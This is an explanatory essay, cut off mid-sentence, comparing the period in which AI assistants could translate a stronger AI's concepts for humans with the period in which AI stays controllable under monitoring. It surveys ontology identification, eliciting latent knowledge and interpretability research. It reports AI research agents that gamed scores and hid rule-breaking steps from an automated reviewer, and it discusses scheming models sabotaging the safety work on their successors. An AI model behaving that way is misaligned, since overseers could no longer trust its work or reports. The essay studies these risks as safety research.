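# Comparing the concept-translation window with the AI control window for early transformative AI

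## Two limited periods in which AI might help make later AI safe

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue the aims its developers intend. Many researchers hope that AI systems built before superintelligence can help solve this problem, known as alignment.

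Two versions of the hope that AI might help make later AI safe each depend on a temporary period. In one, AI assistants are good enough at research to help work out how a more capable AI's concepts relate to human ones, and people can still follow what the assistants tell them. In the other, AI systems do very useful work under monitoring that they cannot defeat, even if they try.

### Why researchers want help from AI

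Both hopes concern early transformative AI, the first AI systems useful enough to speed up research greatly. These systems would be roughly human-level and well short of superintelligence. Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even if the AI is working against its developers. Its paper *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* calls an AI "transformatively useful" if, fully deployed, it could substantially reduce the risk from the AIs that come after it. Redwood thinks this would probably mean speeding up research and development greatly, perhaps thirtyfold.

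The main reason to want such help is that developers will use the same AI to build stronger AI. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a loop in which AI does AI research, the resulting systems do that research better, and capability grows faster and faster. If safety research still depends mainly on human labour, it falls behind, and unless developers hold back for a long time, they soon have systems too capable to control. Carlsmith proposes a second loop in which safe AI does safety research, the results make it safe to use somewhat stronger AI, and the stronger AI does more safety research.

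*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a programme might look like, mostly to criticise it. Researchers start with an AI agent, Agent 0, that can run experiments, and they confirm that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps people gather evidence on whether Agent 1 is scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research at each step. The hope is that each successor is only slightly more capable, so that the current agent can do the research needed to align it. If Agent 0 was scheming after all, it could sabotage the work on Agent 1, and the damage would carry over to later steps.

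Parts of this already work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had groups of five AI agents work on small language models, reducing one known fault at a time, such as deception or caving to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. On all seven faults for which people proposed something, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More important here, every one of these faults came with benchmarks that could score a fix, and no comparable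 benchmark exists for whether somebody has correctly translated a concept.

Some people reject the whole approach. Carlsmith describes a family of views on which AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers make radical progress on alignment. He attributes a strong version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, who as of early 2024 thought that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

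### How a goal can lose its meaning

An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or an AI describes the world. Looking at the same flower bed, a gardener sees flowers and weeds, while a botanist sees species and families. The botanist can describe every plant in far more detail, but no botanical category picks out the weeds, because a weed is a plant that somebody does not want there. A botanist who had never heard of gardening could not carry out the instruction "pull up the weeds", however much botany he knew.

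*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works out the same difficulty for machines. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics, and its programmers give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is clear because temperature in that model depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, which predicts better but in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It cannot evaluate any outcome until something translates the goal into the new model's terms. Humans can face this problem too. *Ontological crisis*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of aims that made sense only within that faith.

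De Blanc found it unsatisfactory to avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading or a reward signal, which do not change when the agent's model does. People who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. An agent with a goal about the signal may try to manipulate it.

Temperature is an easy case, because physicists know how the two descriptions connect. Nobody has a similar account of honesty, or of what it means for people to remain in charge. A superintelligence that learned its own concepts from experience might predict human behaviour very well without representing anything that closely matches either concept. It is unclear how often this would happen. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that concepts converge a good deal in practice: babies learn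 new words from a handful of examples, and neural networks (the kind of program behind current AI) appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. There has been no guarantee of this convergence, and they try to provide one with a mathematical condition.

### Two windows

Concept translation means finding what in an AI's ontology corresponds to a concept people care about, or explaining an AI's concept in terms people can learn. The closest published statement of the hope is *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a language model should teach people its own concepts. Over a long conversation, the model would track what the person knows and where they are confused, and adjust its explanations. The paper builds on earlier work that taught grandmasters chess concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a program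 that plays far better than any human. It describes a hypothetical tutor that would introduce such a concept through puzzles made for the particular player.

Kim and colleagues call the present a "crucial window" for developing these methods. They write that current models are largely cooperative and that most of what these models know is still within human knowledge. They propose having a model explain itself. Using an assistant to explain a more capable AI goes beyond their proposal and is harder, since the assistant must first understand the stronger system.

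The concept-translation window is the range of AI capability that starts where AI can do useful research on concept translation and ends where people can no longer understand its concepts and reasoning.

AI control consists of measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI is misaligned and tries to subvert them. Redwood Research compares it to a careful company's security, which limits the damage employees could do if some of them were working for an attacker. The control window is the range of capability in which AI is very useful but cannot defeat the monitoring and limits placed on it. Redwood Research expects developers to reach this window, building AI that is both transformatively useful and very dangerous before they build AI that is uncontrollable.

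Carlsmith has a similar idea, which he calls a "sweet spot". AI in this zone could radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem, but has no way of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. His discussion brings out several features that apply to both windows:

- An edge can move. Better countermeasures raise the level at which control fails, and AI can help to build them. By the same reasoning, better ways of explaining AI concepts might raise the level at which people lose the thread.
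- The opening edge depends on the job. AI might become useful for helping governments or companies coordinate before it becomes useful for alignment research, so the two windows need not open together.
- A window may not exist. If AI becomes able to defeat its safeguards before it becomes very useful, the closing edge lies below the opening edge and there is nothing in between.

Carlsmith also grants that capability is not really one number. An AI could be a superb mathematician and a poor hacker, so its place on a single scale would depend on which skill mattered. The single scale is good enough for defining the windows, but it can mislead when comparing them, because the skills that let an AI defeat a monitor may differ from those that make it too hard for a human reader to follow.

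The two hopes can support each other. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic of control, both expect control to fail at some point as AI grows more capable. One use they discuss for AI before then is helping people become less confused about alignment, and concept translation would be a way to do that. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth objects that control is not expected to work on superintelligence.

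People in the field already use the phrase "control window". For instance, someone replying to *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* complains that the post underestimates the window's size. "Concept-translation window" is only a descriptive label. Few sources compare the two windows, so any comparison has to draw on separate work on each.

### From capability to calendar time

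Each window is a range of capability, so estimating how many months it will last requires assuming a rate of progress. If capability grows steadily, the duration is the width of the window divided by that rate. But progress may well not be steady. In Carlsmith's first loop, AI speeds up AI research, so the rate rises while the window is open, and the window closes sooner than the initial rate would suggest.

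Redwood Research thinks a developer moving as fast as possible might go from transformatively useful AI to uncontrollable AI in less than a year. It also expects a small group of leading developers to be one to three years ahead of anyone else whose AI would pose a large risk, which would give them some room to slow down. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, thinks full-blown superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of a podcast interview recorded that June.

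Redwood Research offers rough numbers for how long the safety work might take. If safety measures take three months to set up, the remaining research would take 30 years without AI, and AI makes it 30 times faster, then the research takes one year and the whole job takes 15 months. If AI made the research 100 times faster, the total would be about six and a half months, and setup would take nearly half of that. So there are diminishing returns to using a more capable and more dangerous system. The numbers are only illustrative, but 15 months is longer than the year or less that a developer moving at full speed might have, so on these assumptions the developer would have to deliberately wait for the work to be finished.

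Carlsmith therefore finds the sweet spot an attractive place to slow down, since a great deal of AI labour would be available during a pause there, while an earlier pause would rely mostly on human labour. He does not treat this as decisive, because practice at slowing down early may make it easier to slow down later, and he thinks people are right to doubt a developer who promises to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

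### Understanding, restraining and trusting an AI

The concept-translation window depends on whether people can understand an AI, and the control window on whether they can stop it from doing harm. Whether the AI wants to do harm is a separate question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates motive from restraint in its two lines of defence. The first tries to build an aligned model, and the second uses monitoring and access limits to reduce the harm if the model is misaligned. Understanding an AI could help with either defence but isn't enough to provide one.

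In 2016, the program AlphaGo, playing the board game Go against a human champion, made a move that experts did not expect and people watching did not understand. The move, now known as Move 37, put nobody in danger. Redwood Research notes that wildly superhuman skill is harmless in most domains, and that the worrying exceptions are a few such as hacking and persuasion.

The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were restrained but not trustworthy. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, though the monitors may have missed other cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others hid a step that broke the rules, such as using benchmark data, so that an automated reviewer would approve the method. People could easily see what these agents had done. Cheating of this kind need not be scheming, since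 an agent can game a score without any lasting hidden objective.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a case in which an AI with no harmful intent writes a mistaken safety assessment of its successor. Because its training rewarded work that human judges approved of, its remaining mistakes tend to be ones that human judges overlook. The developers find the assessment convincing and deploy a dangerous system. Monitoring for sabotage would not have helped them, because the error was unintentional.

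## What translating concepts requires

An assessment of whether a new AI is safe has to use words such as "harm" and "control". For the assessment to be right, something has to connect those words to the new AI's own picture of the world. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with much simpler words, often "diamond".

### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, discusses how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to argue about what a good outcome looks like. The entry also assumes that the program has unlimited computing power.

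Two things can still go wrong. First, the programmers may not know what their universe is ultimately made of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. Second, even if the programmers know the physics perfectly, they may not know which parts of the AI's model of the world represent diamonds.

The entry illustrates the second difficulty with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input and favours those that predict it well. The programmers understand the output of such a program, because it has to match the feed from the agent's camera, but they don't understand anything inside the program. Even if it contained a model of the world accurate to the last atom, they would have no general way to find the diamonds in it and count them. They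 also can't just ask for pictures of diamonds, since the agent could then have pictures held up to the camera.

Suppose the programmers allow only hypotheses they can read. Every universe the agent considers is made of classical atoms, as physicists might have pictured them in 1900. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms bound to it, and the agent counts those whose list contains exactly four other carbon atoms. This would work in a universe made of classical atoms, but in ours the agent will run into quantum effects, and it cannot adopt quantum mechanics because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer,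 and we can't predict what it would do in ours.

A person in the same position would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it, which is slightly overstated given de Blanc's method, described below. Rebinding can also involve a choice. An agent that has discovered neutrons will notice that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon depends on why anybody wanted diamonds. The entry compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the mental traits that people value in one another.

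According to Arbital, changes in how an AI represents the world will probably cause trouble long before the AI overturns physics. A practical AI would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

A commenter on the entry objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the AI's model by hand, which everybody agrees is hopeless for anything that matters. An AI that had learned from experience what a word refers to could relearn it under a new physics, or, more likely, its beliefs about the word would shift along with its other beliefs. This is a good objection to writing definitions by hand, but it is less reassuring about learned concepts, because people still need some way to tell whether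 the AI has learned the concept they meant.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposed a procedure for carrying a goal from one model to another. Its inputs are the agent's old model O₀, the agent's new model O₁, and a utility function U that assigns a value to every state of the old model. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

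The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to. A second map, which De Blanc writes as φ⁻¹, runs in the opposite direction, although it need not be an exact inverse.

To choose the maps, de Blanc requires that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, work out there what action x would do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. In symbols, for every action x:

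φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best pair of maps matched the ends to the ends, the new second cell to the old second cell, and the new fourth cell to the old third, and it split the middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect.

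De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to this class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor example, the search got stuck on several inferior solutions, and the result above is the best of ten runs. The method also requires someone to write out both models as tables, which is very different from how a neural network stores what it has learned.

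A subtler limit is that the criterion compares only how the two models behave, and neither model includes the programmers' reasons for choosing a goal. De Blanc remarks that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one cell short of the right-hand end, because the corridor is longer than in its old model. That would be the correct answer if the programmers had picked the last cell because it was three steps from the left wall.

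### Value as a weighted sum of features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which people gave feedback on videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known what these people thought they were seeing, they could have interpreted the praise as approval of grasping.

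The formalism begins with a set Ω of features that a person cares about. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning a full record of what happened. Then λ(ξ)(ω) is how strongly feature ω is present in that trajectory, and R(ω) is how much the person likes or dislikes the feature. The value of the trajectory is the weighted sum

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω)·R(ω),

taken over all the features. A blog post, *What’s a good ontology?* (2015), had already described value in much the same way, as a sum over whichever concepts a situation brings to mind.

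The person sees an observation o, not λ(ξ). Lang and Forré write ε(o)(ω) for how strongly the person believes, given o, that feature ω is present. The person's feedback is the same weighted sum, with these beliefs in place of the facts. The task is to infer the true G from this feedback.

When the feedback leaves only one possible G, Lang and Forré call the model of the person complete. The model is complete whenever the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the believed features of the observations. In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations in four unknowns, and the only solution is weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1 on those features, in that order. Alice therefore likes non-linear storytelling and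 scariness, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons.

Nobody can write down a complete list of the features a real person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a model built on different features, such as an AI's own, could replace the person's model. The second model covers the person's model if, for any weights the person might have, some set of weights on the AI's features gives every trajectory the same value and every observation the same feedback. If the covering model is also complete, developers can fit weights on the AI's features and obtain the right G without listing the human features.

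Coverage follows if there is a suitable linear ontology translation, which is a single matrix that converts the AI's feature strengths into the person's for every trajectory. The matrix must also convert the covering model's version of the person's beliefs into the person's actual beliefs.

A made-up garden shows how this works. A person describes the garden by two features, the amount of fruit and the number of flowers, so h = (fruit, flowers). An AI uses three features, a = (apples, flowers, pears). The translation is h = Ta, with

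T = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]].

The first row of T adds apples and pears to get fruit, and the second copies the flowers. The person gives fruit a weight of 1 and flowers a weight of 2, so R = (1, 2). The weights on the AI's features are then TᵀR = (1, 2, 1), where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. With three apples, one flower and two pears, the person counts five fruit and one flower and values the garden at 5 + 2 = 7. The AI's weights give 3 + 2 + 2, which is also 7, and the two values are equal for every garden.

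The example so far assumed that the translation was known. Suppose instead that the developers have to find the AI's weights from the person's ratings, and every garden in the sample has as many apples as pears. The ratings then determine only the sum of the weights on apples and pears. The correct weights (1, 2, 1) fit perfectly, but so do (−3, 2, 5). An AI using the second set would do well on every garden in the sample but would get rid of apples in a garden without pears. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. In this example it leaves more, because the AI distinguishes apples from pears and the person's concept of fruit does not.

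The problem is worse if no observation reveals a feature. If none of the gardens had flowers, the weight on flowers could be anything. Lang and Forré give a more worrying case, in which a person rates four pieces of computer code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but the person misses it. Their believed strength for that feature is therefore zero in all four cases, so the weight they give it has no effect on their ratings. The ratings are compatible with either hating or liking vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the person notices solves the problem, even though they still miss the other one, provided the developers know that they missed it.

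That proviso is the hard part, because developers would need a model of what people fail to notice. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a capable AI to read each case as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They are more confident that a linear translation exists, because researchers have found many human concepts represented linearly inside language models. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing on a real system to others.

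### Asking the AI what it knows

Another approach is to have the AI answer questions in human terms. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard, using another example about a diamond. An AI guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief tamper with the camera and take the diamond while the footage shows nothing wrong.

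If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, it must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and they hope it will also answer honestly when people don't.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and converts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. The two give the same answer unless the footage would fool a person, which is the situation the reporter was meant to handle. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces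 them.

The translation may be easy once somebody has found it. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at every point in space. Converting the predictor's representation into the person's only requires checking which region contains the diamond's coordinates. The difficulty is that nothing in the training favours this conversion over simulating a person.

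Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to make training favour a direct translator over a human simulator. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, but this works only while the predictor is small enough. A direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. As the predictor grows larger and stranger, the mapping gets longer and the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes the simpler reporter. Penalising reporters that take more computing time runs into a similar problem, although they think a clever choice of training data might make this approach work.

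Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine any plausible case where it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a training method can go wrong, but give little evidence of how often it would. An ordinary neural network might well learn the direct translator, but they want a method they can rely on before they hand decisions to a system that can fool them.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that formalizes the central worry. Suppose the evaluator gives perfect feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable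 agent will simulate the evaluator.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues show that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. Such training might still produce an honest agent, and the theorem does not cover methods that look inside the AI, which they recommend exploring. In another respect the result is stronger than concept translation needs, because it rules out a guarantee even assuming that people and the AI already describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't even clear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

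### Whether translation can be fully automatic

The post *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers what would follow if somebody solved the problem. It supposes an algorithm that takes human answers to easy questions and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones. Someone could then add the new case to the training data and run the algorithm again. The post argues that if this can always continue, the process ends with a reporter that answers every question correctly.

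"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" dismisses as absurd the idea that a reporter trained on factual answers about things like diamonds could learn to extend human concepts correctly to very strange situations. In those situations, people have to decide how to extend their concepts, and the decision depends on what they want the concepts for. If the reporter extends them correctly, the paper asks, "where did the information about our values come from?" It conjectures, without a formal proof, that no algorithm can produce such a reporter.

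One example in the replies is a surgical robot whose plan would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would look healthy. But the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirrored dog would starve because it could not live on any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this would ask only whether the dog was healthy. A mirrored diamond, by contrast, would be fine. To determine that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond, the reporter needs information about what people want from each.

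Several replies dispute the inference from always being able to handle one more case to eventually handling every case. One gives the example of a classifier that can judge essays up to a certain length and improves by deleting a blank space from the end of longer ones. Each round lets it handle essays with one more trailing space. It can improve this way forever without learning to judge a long essay that has no spaces to delete. The authors accept this objection and suggest requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. This requirement is much stronger, and an algorithm could be useful without meeting it.

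Other commenters point out that repetition cannot create information, so any information in the final reporter must have come from the original data or the algorithm's assumptions. The authors agree, since they meant the repetition to expose an absurdity. They add that nobody knows how much the original data contains, so a long series of rounds might simply be a slow way of extracting what was already there.

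The argument also depends heavily on the requirement that the reporter never wrongly answer "yes". A reporter with 99 per cent confidence in its first new answer would have less in the next, and its confidence would keep falling as it moved away from the easy cases. This explanation, which is endorsed in one of the replies, avoids a paradox. The proposed way to restore confidence is to train several reporters on different kinds of sensor and accept only the answers they share. But reporters trained on the same labels can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

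A reporter could also decline to answer when a concept stops being clear. A planner that acted only on a definite "yes" would then stay in situations where the question makes sense. Christiano and colleagues likewise limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers, and there are probably many cases in which the diamond is clearly gone and no human could tell. The paper's reply is that knowing when to decline already takes knowledge of human values, as the mirrored dog shows. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a guarantee, but it matters less to someone who would accept a reporter that declines too often.

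The most direct argument doesn't depend on repetition. If two worlds have the same easy cases and answers but differ in the right answer to some hard case, a reporter that must never be wrong has to withhold its "yes" on that case in both. The argument applies only to systems that promise never to make a mistake. It therefore survives the paper's objection that it would also rule out ordinary machine learning, since a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs makes no such promise.

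The post therefore fails to show that automatic translation is impossible. It supports a weaker claim, close to the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, that labels on easy cases cannot by themselves guarantee correct answers on hard ones. A guarantee also requires something else, such as knowledge of how the AI works inside, reasonable assumptions about how it generalises, or people whom the system can consult when a concept does not settle a case. The post also notes that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples.

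### What an assistant could contribute

An AI assistant could help with the parts of this work that take more labour than people can supply, most obviously proposing candidate maps. Arbital suggests searching an AI's model for things with the right structure. For carbon, that would mean an object with six parts of each of three kinds, bound to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The same search could run again whenever the model changed. An assistant could write many such searches and compare what they found, perhaps using tools that put a network's internal activity into words.

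Candidate maps are of little use without test cases that distinguish between them. In the garden example, one basket of apples without pears would have exposed the bad weights. The code example needs a vulnerability that the evaluator can see. For the vault, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person stage the tampering and then label the footage, since that person knows what happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but it can miss one that reasons as well as human concepts allow. Researchers can also build artificial tests with known answers. Lang and Forré propose simulated people whose features and beliefs the experimenter has chosen, and Friedl and colleagues want models with hidden knowledge that others then try to extract. Such tests produce scores, and AI research agents have so far done best on scored tasks.

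The theory has many gaps. Friedl and colleagues want to drop the assumption that people and AI share the same variables. Lang and Forré need results for approximate translations and for values that are not a simple weighted sum. According to Arbital, nobody knows how to do probability theory with a model that moves between levels of detail, even with unlimited computing power. An assistant could attempt all of these problems. A computer can check a proof, but it is harder to check whether a definition captures what people mean by honesty.

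Finally, an assistant could explain the AI's concepts until people understood enough to judge the hard cases themselves. Even under the generous assumption that the assistants are honest and good at science, Christiano and colleagues see a problem, because training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it. They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. With limited resources, the assistants might explain only part of what the stronger AI had learned.

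People would at least have the finished model to study. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who were simulating it. Discovering the universe's rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but matching the code to everyday objects might take only a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. The time estimates are illustrative, and AI help could shorten the work, but a few years is still longer than the year or less that Redwood Research thinks a developer moving at full speed would have.

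## How long an AI's concepts stay within human reach

The concept-translation window closes when people can no longer follow even the best explanations of an AI's concepts, and nobody knows how capable an AI would be at that point. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. According to an older hypothesis, models will become easier to understand for a while before they become harder.

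### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, studies what neural networks have learned by examining their internal parts. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) describes a graph Olah used to show how easy models would be to understand as they became stronger. The post is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah may have put them differently.

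The curve starts high because a very simple model, such as a linear regression, is just a short list of coefficients. It then drops as models become more complicated. Olah thought this was because these models are too small to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on rough, confused substitutes. Stronger models can represent the concepts themselves, so the curve rises again. For example, Olah had found the concepts in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 clearer than those in the less advanced AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until models reached about human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to remain crisp, but more and more of them to be alien to people.

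Olah had seen the curve's rise in real networks, but its final fall was a guess about systems that did not exist in 2019. If the guess is right, interpretability should be useful up to the level of artificial general intelligence, though perhaps not far past it. Early transformative AI, which is roughly human-level, would then be near the top of the curve, so people would understand AI concepts best at about the time they most needed to.

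Hubinger doubts that the final fall in interpretability has to happen. He thinks it appears on the graph only because the graph assumes a human overseer. For an "amplified" overseer, a person working with AI assistants, interpretability might keep improving or level off at a high point. The concept-translation window stays open if the assistants teach the person the alien concept. But if they study the concept themselves and report that it is harmless, no human understands it and the person has to trust them.

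People might also fail to understand a model because it is too large. Olah believed that researchers could turn a network back into code that people can read, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A person could understand each line and still be unable to hold the whole program in mind. Olah has since been less confident that everything in a network can be read. The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes him as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

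### What single neurons represent

A neural network consists of many units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Researchers try to work out what a neuron represents by looking at which inputs make it respond. For years they kept finding neurons that responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, Olah's example of a network with clear concepts, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they store the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, and reading neurons one at a time would not work.

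In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. He thinks the famous neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cat faces, car fronts, fox faces and some flames all have this outline and activate the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". Each step in this sequence makes sense, even though the first and last items look unrelated. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation.

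He tested the idea on Qwen3-32B, a large language model that anyone can download, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of them, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

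Other groups have reached related results. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It found that neurons give an equally sparse description, although researchers had turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were the wrong units.

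GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so any progress Cammarata made on it came from better tools and a different way of looking at it. This supports Hubinger's point that a model's readability depends partly on who is reading it. But the size of the improvement is unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. One figure counts neurons and the other counts poles, so the higher figure for the newer model is also only weak support for the rising part of Olah's curve.

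Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still look mixed. This seems fair, because if a chain of associations can count as a single meaning, only a very disorderly neuron would fail to meet the definition. Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together be part of a plan to take over the world, and a list of what each neuron detects would not reveal the plan.

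A feature inside a model can have a clear label without doing what the label suggests. In a small experiment, Munigety (2026), *From Correlation to Cause*, tested a small version of GPT-2 on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other. The model had to supply the missing name. Munigety found fifteen features (directions found by a sparse autoencoder) that each responded strongly to one name. After he removed all fifteen at once, the model still chose the right name in 98 per cent of cases, although the labels would have led a reader to think it relied on them.

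None of this tests the last part of Olah's curve. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so it isn't surprising that many of their neurons represent things people recognise. A better test would use a system that is far ahead of people in some field and did not learn it from them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

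Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. The researchers assumed that it prefers this line to the others because the line contains more of some concept. They recorded the network's activations at each step of the chosen line, written z⁺, and at each step of a worse line, written z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step t:

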